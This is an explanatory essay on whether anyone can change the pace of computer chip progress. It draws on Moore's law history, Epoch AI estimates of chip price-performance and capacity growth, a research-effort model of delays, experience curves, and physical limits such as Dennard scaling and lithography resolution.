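# Can anyone change the pace of computer chip progress?

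## What does it mean for hardware to advance, and how fast is it advancing?

A computer chip is a small piece of silicon that holds a very large number of transistors, the electrical switches a computer uses to store and process information. For sixty years, manufacturers have packed more and more transistors onto each chip, while the cost of each transistor has fallen. This made personal computers, smartphones and, more recently, large AI models affordable. Hardware progress means improvement in what the best available chips can do, per chip, per dollar or per unit of energy.

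Governments are interested in chips partly because chips are easier to act on than the other ingredients of AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) points out that officials can detect, count and withhold hardware, which they can hardly do with data or algorithms, and that very few companies can make it. The paper lists changing the overall pace of AI progress among the things policymakers might try to do with that power. People who want chips to improve faster expect cheaper and more capable AI, and some of them want the economic and military strength that comes with it. Those who want slower improvement mostly want more time to make AI safe.

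The best-known description of the pace is Moore's law, the observed trend that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. In 1965 *Electronics* magazine asked Gordon Moore, who worked at the chipmaker Fairchild and later at Intel, to forecast the industry's next ten years. According to The Chipletter's *Moore on Moore*, Moore plotted the few chips then in existence, the largest with 50 to 60 components, saw that the count had doubled every year, and extended the line to 65,000 components by 1975. In 1975 he used newer data to change the doubling time to about two years. The popular 18-month version came from Dave House, an Intel colleague who was talking about computer performance, and Moore denied ever having said it.

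Moore was tracking the number of components per chip at which each component costs least. Putting more components on a chip spreads the fixed cost of making it, but with too many, a defect is more likely to ruin the whole chip. Better manufacturing raises the number at which cost per component is lowest, so Moore's law has always been about costs as much as engineering. In 1975, Moore attributed about as much of the growth in components per chip to larger chips as to smaller components, and much of the rest to removing wasted space from the layout.

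### One AI chip, from design to data centre

An AI chip is a processor built to do enormous numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Its life begins at a design company. Nvidia is the largest, and Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design their own. Most of these companies own no fab, which is a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers. They send the design to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which fabricates nearly all leading AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. (Epoch AI is a research group that collects data on computing power and other inputs to AI.)

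The fab starts with a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, and builds transistors and wiring on it layer by layer. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto a light-sensitive coating, and other machines then etch the pattern into the material or lay new material over it. Shorter wavelengths of light can print finer patterns. Older machines use deep ultraviolet light (DUV), and the newest use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV) with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. The Dutch company ASML makes all the world's EUV machines.

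Each generation of chip manufacturing technology is called a process node and has a name such as "5 nm" or "3 nm". The newest nodes in volume production are called the leading edge. The names are labels, not measurements. On an industry roadmap that The Chipletter cites, "5 nm" chips have transistor gates spaced 48 nanometres apart and metal wires spaced 36 nanometres apart. A "2 nm" label therefore doesn't mean that transistors are already a few atoms wide.

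To become an AI chip, the processor that comes off the wafer must be joined to memory that can supply data as fast as it calculates. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make this high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by stacking memory chips on top of one another, and they ship the stacks to TSMC. TSMC then joins processor and memory into one unit using an advanced packaging process called CoWoS ("chip on wafer on substrate"). Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* tracks leading-edge wafers, CoWoS packaging and HBM because a shortage of any one of them holds up the finished product. HBM is the most expensive part of an AI chip and was perhaps the tightest constraint on production in late 2025.

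Server makers then mount the chips in racks. Nvidia's most common rack for its Blackwell generation holds 72 chips and costs around 3 million dollars. Each chip draws roughly 1,000 watts at full load, or roughly 2,000 including cooling and the building's other equipment, so a delivered chip may sit unused until a data centre with enough electricity is available.

### Better chips, more chips, and who gets them

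Somebody could intervene at many points in the chip supply chain, with different effects. An intervention could change how good the best chips are, how many chips the industry makes, or who receives them. Compute supply, the total computing capacity of the chips made and sold in a period, depends on both the quality and the number of chips.

Nvidia's recent sales illustrate the difference. By Epoch AI's estimates, Nvidia sold about 1.07 million AI chips in the third quarter of 2024 and about 1.21 million in the first quarter of 2025, a rise of 14%. The total computing capacity of the chips sold doubled, because Nvidia had moved its customers from the Hopper generation to Blackwell, and a Blackwell chip has about two and a half times the computing capacity of a Hopper. Much of that gain comes from extra silicon, however. A Blackwell chip contains two dies (the pieces of processor cut from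 a wafer) where a Hopper has one, so factories had to produce roughly 60% more dies for the chips Nvidia sold. A new fab that runs an existing process increases the number of chips but doesn't improve the best chip available.

Export restrictions primarily affect who receives the chips. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market, limiting its performance to comply with American rules, but the US government restricted that chip also in April 2025. According to Epoch AI, quarterly spending on the H20 fell from $4.4 billion at the start of 2025 to $0.2 billion in the third quarter. Over the same period, worldwide quarterly spending on all the AI chips Epoch covers rose from about $42 billion to $51 billion.

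Access to AI computing capacity has been very uneven. Since 2022, about 72% of the world's capacity has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, which uses customs records and production data. Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

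Over longer periods, the three quantities affect one another. Sales pay for research, so a company that loses customers may later have less to spend on better chips, and better chips attract new buyers. But these effects take years and may be small, and an intervention that clearly changed one quantity is not by itself evidence about the other two.

### How fast chips are improving

For buyers of AI chips, the most useful measure of quality is price-performance, the computing speed per inflation-adjusted dollar. Price alone is misleading. The price of Nvidia's top AI chip rose from $5,700 in 2016 (the P100) to $34,000 in 2022 (the H100), but the H100 provides 17 times as much computing speed per dollar.

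Epoch AI calculates price-performance from what customers actually bought. For every quarter from 2023 to 2025 it takes each chip's peak speed, multiplies by the number sold, adds up the results, and divides by the total price in constant 2025 dollars. A trend line through the twelve quarters rises by about 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%, which means that the computing a dollar buys doubles every 1.7 years. (Comparing only the first quarter with the last gives something closer to 40%.)

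The growth was uneven. Price-performance rose only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, while buyers kept ordering the H100, and then roughly 100% a year as Blackwell replaced it. The 49% figure therefore averages a period of slow growth and one large jump between chip generations, and three years are too few to tell whether that rate will last. Growth has been slower over the longer period since the early 2010s, with performance per dollar doubling about every 2.5 years across chip generations, or 32% a year.

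AI developers have learned to work with less precise numbers, moving from 32 bits to 8 or even 4, and halving the precision roughly doubles a chip's speed. Epoch multiplies speed by the number of bits, so this gain largely cancels out. The 49% therefore has to come from denser transistors, better architecture, larger chips and changes in price.

Price-performance also depends on the seller's profit, which is included in the price. Epoch AI estimates that a Blackwell B200 costs about $6,400 to produce, and it uses a sale price of $33,000 to $42,000 for the version that Nvidia sells in its racks. If Nvidia halved its prices, the price-performance of its chips would double even though the chips hadn't improved. Google's TPU v6e has about two and a half times the average price-performance of late 2025, but this is partly because Epoch prices it at what Google pays its suppliers, without the margin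 that an outside customer would pay.

Other measures give somewhat different speeds. Raw performance per chip has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015. Energy efficiency has improved more slowly. The B200 of 2024 does roughly three times as much computation per watt as the A100 of 2020. All of these measures describe peak performance on paper, and a real workload can spend much of its time waiting for memory or for data from another chip. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li built an index for running AI agents and found that the world's capacity for this work grew 4.6-fold in one year, while raw 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

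### How fast capacity is growing

Total AI computing capacity has grown much faster than price-performance. Epoch AI estimates that capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1), doubling every seven months.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts chips in H100-equivalents, based on how many 8-bit operations each chip can perform per second. A million of Google's TPU v7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Chip companies rarely publish how many units they sell, so Epoch estimates Nvidia's sales by splitting its reported revenue among products and dividing by estimated prices. In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China. Epoch's model estimated 4.3 million and 2.5 million, which is close enough for calculating a growth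 rate but not for fine comparisons between quarters.

Epoch AI describes the 3.3-fold figure as growth in total capacity, but fits the trend to the capacity added by each quarter's chip sales. This often makes little difference, because when sales grow at a steady exponential rate, the total soon grows at the same rate. It matters more when growth is changing, and growth has been slowing. In its newest analysis, from October 2026, Epoch finds that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly 6-fold in 2023, during the rush that followed ChatGPT. The 3.3-fold figure is an average that includes that surge, so 2.5-fold better describes current growth.

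### Better chips or more money

Capacity sold has grown about 3.3-fold a year through both better chips and higher spending. Each year, buyers have spent about 2.2 times as much as the year before, and each dollar has bought about 1.5 times as much capacity. Capacity sold equals spending multiplied by price-performance, so the spending figure comes from dividing growth in capacity by growth in price-performance (3.3 ÷ 1.49 ≈ 2.2).

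Because these factors multiply, their shares of the growth are best compared using logarithms. The natural logarithm of 3.3 is 1.19, of which price-performance accounts for 0.40 and spending for 0.80 (the parts are rounded). Better chips therefore account for about one third of the growth and more spending for about two thirds. The capacity figures begin in 2022 and the price-performance figures in 2023, so the two series do not quite match.

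Epoch AI's quarterly spending table allows a check within a single dataset. Added up by year and expressed in 2025 dollars, spending on the chips it covers was about 39 billion dollars in 2023, 120 billion in 2024 and 196 billion in 2025. Combined with the change in price-performance, that gives:

| | 2023 to 2024 | 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI chips | ×3.1 | ×1.6 |
| Computing per dollar | ×1.23 | ×1.91 |
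| Computing capacity bought | ×3.8 | ×3.1 |
| Share of growth from computing per dollar | about 15% | about 57% |

The one-third share is therefore an average of two very different years. Money did nearly all the work in 2024, when customers bought three times as much of much the same chip, and better chips did more than half of it in 2025. (Epoch's counts for AMD, Amazon and Huawei begin only in 2024, so the first column exaggerates the jump in spending a little.)

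An older Epoch analysis of a related question points the same way. According to IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*, the analysis attributed about 40% of the growth in the computing used to train AI models to using more chips, 27% to better chips and 33% to longer training runs. Excluding longer runs, more chips contributed about 1.5 times as much as better chips.

A split like this is an accounting exercise and does not show cause and effect. If price-performance had not improved since 2023, capacity growth would probably have fallen by more than a third, because buyers would have been less willing to spend 196 billion dollars on chips no better than the ones they already had.

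### What counts as influence

An actor's influence on the pace is the difference between what happens and what would have happened without that actor. A government that pays for a fab adds nothing to world supply if the company would have built the same fab anyway, perhaps in another country. Similarly, world spending on AI chips rose after the American restriction on the H20, but it might have risen further without the restriction, and we can't tell from sales figures alone.

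An influence on hardware progress can cause a one-time delay or change the rate of progress, and these have very different effects over a decade. Suppose price-performance grows 49% a year and some event sets the industry back by exactly one year. From then on, a dollar buys about two thirds of the computing performance it would otherwise have bought (1 ÷ 1.49), and the gap never grows beyond one year. It may even close if research continued during the delay and the next generation arrives on schedule.

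If somebody instead lowered the growth rate from 49% to 36% and kept it there, chips would be a little over one year behind after five years and 2.3 years behind after ten. At that point, a dollar would buy 40% as much computing as it otherwise would. A lasting change of rate eventually outweighs any single delay, but somebody has to keep working to maintain it year after year.

Such a slowdown would also be hard to detect. The 36% in this example is the lower end of Epoch's 90% interval for the actual growth rate, so an actor could slow price-performance growth to that rate for three years and the change would barely stand out from the noise in the data.

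## What drives chip improvement, and how much would a change in effort change it?

Whether an intervention delays chip progress once or slows it for good depends on what makes chips improve. One obvious driver is research, since companies employ more and more engineers to improve chips. Another is production, since manufacturers usually get better at making a product the more of it they make. Many people in the industry would add that Moore's law became a schedule, which each company kept to because it expected its rivals to. Research and production both fit the same simple equation, but halving one would eventually delay progress almost nine times as long as halving the other.

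### Ever more research for the same progress

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) measures how much research it took to keep Moore's law going. From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors on a processor doubled about every two years, which is continuous growth of about 35% a year. The paper treats that rate as constant. Research effort rose 18-fold over the same period, so by 2014 a given amount of research produced about one eighteenth as much growth as it had in 1971.

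To measure effort, they added up the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 makers of chipmaking equipment around the world, and divided the total by the average income of American men with a university degree. The result is the number of skilled people the money could have hired, although companies spend part of it on machines and materials. Dividing by pay keeps a general rise in salaries from counting as more research. It also means that if companies run out of the best people and hire less able ones for less money, the extra people count for less.

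Deciding which research to count was harder. Semiconductors accounted for 75% of Intel's patents in 1970 but only 8% in 2010, so much of Intel's later spending may have had little to do with packing in more transistors. In Bloom and colleagues' baseline estimate, research effort rises 18-fold, or about 6.7% a year (ln 18 ÷ 43). When they use patents to pick out the semiconductor share of each company's research, effort rises only 8-fold, or about 4.8% a year. A broader count gives 26-fold, or about 7.6% a year.

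Bloom and colleagues suggest that companies kept paying for the extra research because demand for better chips grew fast enough to make it worth the price. By their measure, chips are among the easier things to improve. Research productivity fell by about 7% a year while chips improved by 35% a year, so each 1% of improvement made further progress only about 0.2% harder. For the American economy as a whole, the figure is more than 3%.

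Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a commentary, objects to measuring research productivity by doublings in chip density. By its count, chips had become about 32 million times as dense, so the next doubling would add far more transistors than the first did, and it is unsurprising that it takes more people. Measured by transistors added per researcher, productivity has risen greatly. This is a fair objection to the phrase "harder to find", but it doesn't affect how long a cut in research would set chips back, because that calculation doesn't depend on the size of the diminishing returns.

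### How long a cut in research would set chips back

Let A be the performance of the best chips (transistors per chip, say) and R the world's research effort on chips, whether people or AI systems do the work. The model that Bloom and colleagues use, in a slightly more general form, is

(1/A) · dA/dt = c · R^k · A^(−b)

The left side is the growth rate of performance, and c is a constant. The exponent k determines how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If k is 1, doubling the researchers doubles the growth rate. If k is below 1, the growth rate less than doubles because researchers partly get in each other's way. The exponent b describes how much harder progress becomes as chips improve, and is about 0.2 for chips. The equation includes no physical limit, so it can only apply while chips can still be improved.

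If effort R grows at a steady rate n, then R^k grows at rate k·n, while A^b grows at b times the growth rate of performance A. Performance can grow steadily only if these two rates are equal, so its long-run growth rate is k·n/b. With k = 1, n = 6.7% and b just under 0.2, this gives the 35% a year that chips achieved.

The level of effort does not appear in that result. If somebody suddenly halved the world's chip research and the remaining half kept growing at 6.7% a year, performance would eventually grow at 35% a year again, but it would always be behind where it would otherwise have been. If effort grew more slowly, performance would too, for as long as that lasted, and if effort stopped growing, progress would dwindle.

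How far behind chips would fall follows from rearranging the equation. Multiplying both sides by b·A^b gives

d(A^b)/dt = b · c · R^k

With k = 1, A^b is proportional to all the research anyone has ever done on chips. To double the number of transistors on a chip, the industry has to add about 14% to that total. Because effort has grown at rate n for a long time, the total at the time of the cut is R/n, or about 15 years of research at the current level.

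Now cut effort to a fraction f, and let it grow at the old rate from there. After t years the accumulated total has grown by a factor of 1 − f + f·e^(nt), where it would otherwise have grown by e^(nt). The lag L is the number of years since the uncut path stood at the same total, so e^(n(t−L)) = 1 − f + f·e^(nt), and therefore

L = −ln( f + (1 − f)·e^(−nt) ) / n

The formula does not include b or c. With n at 6.7% a year, it gives the lags in the first three rows below. The lags in the last two rows come from the same method of comparing accumulated totals.

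| World research effort on chips | Lag after 10 years | Lag after 30 years | Eventual lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% lower | 4 weeks | 7 weeks | 8 weeks |
| 10% lower | 9 months | 16 months | 19 months |
| Half | 4.2 years | 8.5 years | 10.3 years |
| Half for one year, then back to normal | 3 months | under 4 weeks | none |
| Growing half as fast | 1.3 years | 7.7 years | keeps increasing |

At 6.7% annual growth in research effort, half of all the chip research ever done took place in the last 10.3 years, so halving the effort would eventually put the industry 10.3 years behind.

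With transistor counts doubling every two years, a lag of 4.2 years means that chips would hold less than a quarter of the transistors they would otherwise have held. In the other direction, doubling world effort would put chips about 5.9 years ahead after a decade. But both shifts would require a sustained change in total world effort. A funder who adds 1% to that effort would bring chips forward by about a month over ten years.

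The distinction between a delay and a lower rate is also less useful over a decade than in theory. If research effort halved, growth in transistor counts would drop at once from 35% to about 17% a year and recover only to 23% after ten years, so the delay would look like a slowdown for the whole decade. Halving the growth rate of effort has little effect at first, and takes about 33 years to set chips back further than halving effort itself does. Progress over the next ten years therefore depends mostly on how much research the world does, while the growth rate of that research matters more over the next fifty.

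### How much the research model can bear

Bloom and colleagues compared rising research effort with a rate of chip improvement that they assumed was constant. They did not observe a change in research effort with everything else held fixed. The data would look the same if chips improved for some other reason and companies spent more on research because they had become richer. The formula's estimate of the lag therefore assumes that research causes the improvement. That is plausible, since people have to work out how to make transistors smaller, but the 18-fold increase in research doesn't prove it.

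Another uncertainty is how much progress increases when more people work at the same time, which the exponent k measures. If two teams are solving the same problem, losing one of them doesn't slow progress. Bloom and colleagues set k to 1 in their main results, check them at three quarters, and say that economists have no agreed value. They expect k to be lower for a sudden change than for a gradual one, because a company that tries to double its research within a year will struggle to find good people and useful work for them. Including k in the lag formula replaces f with f^k and n with k·n. Halving effort still eventually causes a lag of 10.3 years, since k cancels, but the lag builds more slowly when k is lower. After ten years it is 3.5 years if k is three quarters, and 2.6 years if k is one half.

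Uncertainty about how much research effort has grown only slightly changes the estimated lag a decade after a cut, though it changes the eventual lag more. If effort rose 8-fold between 1971 and 2014, halving it would put chip progress 4.4 years behind after a decade and 14.3 years behind eventually. If effort rose 26-fold, the lags would be 4.1 and 9.1 years. In the first years after a cut, the lag is roughly the share of effort cut times the years elapsed, whatever the growth rate, because an industry doing half the research makes about half the progress.

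### Learning by making

In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of building a given model of aeroplane falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number built doubles. This pattern, called the experience curve, also fits chips well. Estimates in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) imply that the cost of a transistor fell by about 44% with each doubling of cumulative production, and the cost of DRAM, the standard kind of memory chip, by about 38%.

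If chips get cheaper because manufacturers gain experience making them, then anyone who buys more chips helps to improve them, and hardware progress is tied much more closely to compute supply. But cost might instead fall with time, however many chips are made, in which case extra purchases wouldn't speed up the fall. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested both ideas on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. For a series of past dates, the researchers fitted each rule to the data up to that date and used it to predict later costs. Cumulative production predicted cost slightly better than time did.

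The difference was small for a reason the economist Devendra Sahal had pointed out earlier. When production grows by a steady percentage every year, cumulative production does too, so if cost falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative production, it also falls by a fixed percentage each year. Nagy and colleagues found that production had grown roughly like this for almost all of the technologies they studied.

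Lafond and colleagues repeated the comparison with a better statistical model and 51 technologies, and forecasts using production were again only slightly more accurate than those using time alone. For transistors, the typical year-to-year error (in natural logarithms of cost) was 0.240 using time and 0.226 using production. For DRAM, it was 0.383 using time and 0.380 using production. Even this comparison favors production, because the forecaster has to know future output in advance.

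Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested only the time trend, on 53 technologies. They treat each year's surprise as permanent, so after a bad year, cost falls at the usual rate from the higher level instead of returning to the old trend line. On average, this predicted costs better than a fixed line. If it holds for chips, the industry would not make up for a lost year later, whereas in the research model the effect of a one-year cut slowly disappears. The evidence is indirect, since many of the series have only 15 or 20 data points and prices jump for many reasons other than research.

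Forecasting contests can't show whether rising production makes costs fall. Cheaper chips attract more buyers, so production would rise as cost fell even if experience had no effect on cost. To separate the two effects, economists need a case in which production changed for reasons unrelated to cost, and preferably one in which it didn't simply grow exponentially.

In *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020) studied American military production during the Second World War. The armed forces ordered what the battlefield required, and from March 1942 the official criteria for placing contracts put speed of delivery first and left out price. Orders rose sharply, levelled off and then fell as the war developed. Ford's production of the M-20 armoured car peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring, but the hours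 of labour per car kept falling. This is what one would expect if costs depend on how many cars the factory has built so far, rather than how many it is building now.

The study splits the fall in cost into a part that follows each product's own cumulative production and a part that follows the calendar and is common to all products. It does this for three sets of data:

| Wartime data | Share credited to experience | Share credited to time |
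|---|---|---|
| Labour per unit, 152 monthly series for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 67% | 33% |
| Unit cost early and late in the war, 523 products | 40% | 60% |
| Contract prices, branches of the War Department | 46% | 54% |

A roughly even split between experience and time is a fair reading, but the labour figures are more reliable than the contract prices. In the contract prices, the effect of experience is not statistically significant once time is included, and it disappears if each branch has its own time trend. Lafond and colleagues also had no monthly data on research, so some of the effect they attribute to experience may come from research that grew alongside production.

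The wartime results are good evidence that a fab gets cheaper to run as it makes more chips on an existing process, but weaker evidence that making more of today's chips brings the next process node closer. Wartime factories mostly made fixed designs in large numbers, and Boeing's B-17 bomber barely changed after the first few hundred. Chipmakers, however, replace their manufacturing process every few years.

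Still, suppose experience is the whole cause, and cost is proportional to cumulative output raised to the power −w. Then computing per dollar, which is one divided by cost, follows the same equation as before, with output in place of research effort, k = 1 and b = 1/w. The lag formula is also the same, except that n is now the growth rate of output.

Output has grown much faster than research. In the data of Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, the number of transistors produced grew at a continuous rate of about 0.58 a year, which is close to 80% a year, and DRAM output grew at 0.63. Halving output permanently would therefore eventually set transistor progress back by only 1.2 years, with most of that delay occurring within three years. The reason is the same as for research. At this growth rate, the industry made half of all the transistors in history within the last 1.2 years. Doubling output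 would also gain only 1.2 years. If experience accounts for half of the improvement, as in the wartime data, and the other half depends only on time, the delay shrinks to about 0.6 years.

These lags are short partly because output is measured in transistors. Output of transistors grows so fast largely because each chip contains more of them, which is the improvement that experience is supposed to explain. Without the 35% a year that comes from transistors per chip, the remaining growth, in the number and size of chips, is around 23% a year. If engineers learn from each chip or wafer they process, and not from each transistor on it, halving output would delay progress by about three years, still well short of the ten-year delay from halving research.

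The two explanations also overlap in practice. Companies fund research from sales and do more of it when they expect to make more chips, so a lasting fall in production would probably reduce research too. The longer lag would then apply, at least to the extent that research fell. A restriction that closed some production lines without affecting research budgets would slow hardware progress much less.

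### Keeping to the schedule

According to *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), a history of Moore's law at Fairchild and Intel, Gordon Moore deliberately used the law to push engineers, sell chips and beat competitors. Intel could not keep the pace alone. Halving a component's area means shrinking its length and width to 71% of their previous size, which requires more precise lithography machines and purer chemicals, and Intel relied on other companies for both. Moore and close associates therefore promoted the law throughout the industry and set up national, then international, technology roadmaps that laid out what each part of the industry would need to have ready and when.

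Brooks's *The End of Moore's Law* describes how this worked for memory. When the standard chip held 16 kilobits, every manufacturer knew roughly when customers would expect 64. Computer makers planned their machines a couple of years ahead around the memory they expected to be available, so a chip company that was late would lose orders. Being early could bring some advantage, but it also had drawbacks. Moore later remarked that the law had become something that "almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress" (quoted in van Gerven's *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*).

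There are good reasons to doubt that belief alone set the industry's pace. Mollick (2006) notes that people regard Moore's law as the leading example of a self-fulfilling prophecy, but finds this view hard to reconcile with the law's actual record. In two cases, the schedule followed what engineers could do. Moore lengthened the doubling period in his forecast in 1975, which he would not have had to do if belief had been enough to keep the industry doubling every year. Brooks recalls that manufacturers also came to agree on when the pace should slow a little.

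The industry has also sped up its schedule. In the second half of the 1990s, it went from introducing a new generation of manufacturing technology every three years to every two, and chip prices fell faster than before. Economists have attributed some of the faster price decline to fierce competition between Intel and AMD, so it is hard to say how much the shorter cycle contributed. But the shorter cycle suggests that the usual pace was not the fastest possible.

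Expectations seem to work through research effort rather than as a separate cause of progress. A common timetable affects how much companies spend (R in the equation) and how well their work fits together (c). Chipmaking needs such a timetable more than most industries because, as Flamm points out in *Measuring Moore's Law*, its innovation was coordinated and synchronized across many engineering fields. A new lithography machine earns nothing until there is a light-sensitive coating that works with it. Without a roadmap, some suppliers would finish years before anyone could use their product and others would hold everyone up, so the same research budget would produce less progress.

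A single company that slows down loses customers to rivals that don't, and the best available chip hardly changes. If all the companies agreed to plan for a later date, none would lose customers to the others, and they would save money. But the agreement would be fragile, since any one of them could profit by quietly releasing its chips early. The IEEE International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, which Asterisk's *How Hardware Affects AI Progress* identifies as the successor to the old roadmaps, both forecasts progress and helps plan it. Its publishers could set a slower timetable, but chipmakers would probably ignore one that they knew they could beat.

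Brooks argues that a dependable schedule also influenced the direction of progress by discouraging unusual computer designs. The Lisp Machine and the Connection Machine, both from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Japan's fifth-generation computer project each lost their advantage when ordinary processors caught up a few years later. The main exception was graphics processors, from which today's AI chips developed. When ordinary chips improve more slowly, a better design keeps its lead for longer and is more worth developing. Some of the effort that no longer goes into smaller transistors may therefore still produce better chips.

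### Which research disappears

The lag formula treats all research effort as interchangeable, but a real cut falls on particular people and projects. If managers choose what to drop, they will presumably start with the work they consider least promising, so a 10% cut might delay progress by much less than nine months over a decade. Extra funding may likewise speed up progress by less than the formula predicts, because it may go to projects that companies had already considered and rejected.

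An outsider can target the research that matters most to chip progress. Suppose one necessary field, such as the light source for lithography machines, accounts for 2% of the world's chip research, and an outsider halves that research. World effort falls by 1%, and the formula gives a lag of four weeks after ten years. But if the next process node can't go ahead without that field, the industry advances only as fast as the field does, and the lag is about 4.2 years, more than fifty times as long.

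That larger figure assumes that nobody replaces the missing expertise. Chipmakers waiting for a light source would have strong reasons to pay for one. Engineers from neighbouring fields could move over, though they might need years to learn work that only a few hundred people can do. The delay would then depend mainly on how quickly the industry could rebuild the expertise, and total research spending would not predict it well.

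## How far do physical limits fix the pace?

If the world lost its experts on light sources, chipmakers could pay to train new ones, but no amount of money can change the laws of physics. The research model does not include these laws. Chipmakers reached a limit on voltage about twenty years ago, and printing finer patterns keeps getting more expensive. Transistors still use far more energy than the physical minimum.

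### When smaller transistors stopped running cooler

For about thirty years, engineers could shrink transistors without making chips hotter. *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues, 1974) explained how. Engineers divide the transistor's voltages and all its dimensions by the same factor κ, including the thickness of the insulation under its gate (the terminal that switches it on and off). The smaller transistor carries 1/κ of the current at 1/κ of the voltage, so it uses 1/κ² of the power. It also covers 1/κ² of the area, so power per square millimetre stays the same, even though each transistor switches κ times as fast. The team's test transistors, built with κ = 5, behaved much as predicted.

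This pattern, known as Dennard scaling, follows from a short formula:

power per area = transistors per area × capacitance × clock rate × voltage²

Capacitance is the charge that a transistor and its wires need for each volt. Under Dennard scaling, the number of transistors per area changes by κ², the capacitance of each by 1/κ, the clock rate by κ and the square of the voltage by 1/κ². These factors multiply to 1, so power per area stays the same. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) gives 1.4 as the typical κ for one generation. Each generation therefore put twice as many transistors in the same area and ran them 1.4 times as fast, on the same power. If the voltage stays fixed, power per area doubles with every generation. Even if designers also keep the clock rate fixed, power per area rises 1.4-fold.

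Voltage stopped falling because a transistor never switches off completely. Below the threshold voltage at which it turns on, its current falls at best tenfold for every 60-millivolt drop in gate voltage at room temperature. That rate depends on temperature, not on the transistor's size, and Dennard and colleagues warned in 1974 that it would not scale with everything else. At that rate, lowering the threshold by 120 millivolts makes a switched-off transistor leak a hundred times as much current. Lowering the supply voltage without lowering the threshold makes the transistor slower. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, 2005) reported that supply voltages had fallen slowly, if at all, since the 130 nm generation. The insulation under the gate had also become so thin that current leaked through it (Shape of Code, 2026).

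Chips were already running hot by then, because designers had raised clock rates faster than transistors were speeding up. Horowitz and colleagues put the rise in power per area at 30-fold. Processors had reached about 130 watts, the limit for air cooling according to the National Research Council. Single-processor performance had grown by more than 50% a year for 16 years before its growth slowed sharply. *A New Golden Age for Computer Architecture* (Hennessy and Patterson, 2019) dates the end of Dennard scaling a little later than other sources do, with scaling slowing significantly in 2007 and almost gone by 2012.

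Designers responded by putting several processor cores on each chip. Two cores at half speed can do the work of one at full speed with less power, because slower circuits can run at a lower voltage. But the work has to be divided between the cores, and ordinary software is often hard to divide. If 1% of a program's running time can't be split up, 64 cores run the program less than 40 times as fast as one core, while drawing power for all 64. This is much less of a problem for AI models, because most of their work consists of multiplications that can run side by side on chips with thousands of small arithmetic units.

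### Printing finer patterns

Chipmakers also have to print the smaller transistors. The finest detail a lithography machine can print in one exposure is

smallest feature = k × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how much light the machine's optics can collect. The factor k (unrelated to the exponent in the research model) covers everything else about the process. ASML gives its physical minimum as 0.25, and a realistic value is 0.3. At that realistic value, with EUV light of 13.5 nm, the standard aperture of 0.33 gives features of about 12 nm. ASML's newest machines, called High-NA, have an aperture of 0.55, which gives about 7 nm. Lowering k to its minimum would only reduce these sizes to 10 and 6 nm.

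A chipmaker can print features smaller than these sizes by exposing the same layer several times with different patterns, but each extra pass adds cost. The formula therefore limits what one exposure can print, and how much smaller a chipmaker goes depends largely on how much it will spend.

For example, ASML shipped the first High-NA machine to Intel in December 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*, but TSMC plans to use the machines in high-volume production only from 2030. Each costs around 400 million dollars, roughly double the price of a standard EUV machine, according to TrendForce (2026). In April 2026, a senior TSMC executive said the price was too high and the company's existing machines were sufficient, TechNode (2026) reported. ASML and TSMC (2026) jointly announced the 2030 date in September. TSMC's chief executive, C.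 C. Wei, explained on an October earnings call that by 2030 the technology would be close to mature and cheap enough for mass production, as 张 reports in *台积电法说会* (2026).

Cost is a reason to wait before adopting High-NA machines. IBM researchers found that one High-NA exposure can cost up to 2.5 times as much as a standard one, according to TechPowerUp, though it is much cheaper when it replaces four. At that price, High-NA saves money only on layers that would otherwise need three or more standard exposures. TSMC expects more layers to need High-NA as transistors become more complicated.

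High-NA faces technical obstacles as well as cost. Samsung had hoped to use it for its 2 nm and 1.4 nm processes but found that it needed more work, and now aims for about 2030, according to TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Eyes High-NA EUV for 1nm around 2030* (2026). Intel is adopting it first, in a process called 14A that should reach high volume in 2028, Bits&Chips (2026) reports.

Finer printing also doesn't necessarily shrink a transistor. ASML advertises that High-NA can print features 1.7 times smaller in a single exposure, and so allow 2.9 times the transistor density (ASML, *TWINSCAN EXE:5200B*). But the gates on a "3 nm" chip are about 48 nm apart, twice the spacing of 12 nm lines with equal gaps between them. The 2022 industry roadmap still puts the gates 38 nm apart in 2037, according to *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023).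 Standard EUV machines can already print lines closer together than that, so something other than printing must be keeping the gates apart. The 2.9 figure is best read as the most that better printing could allow.

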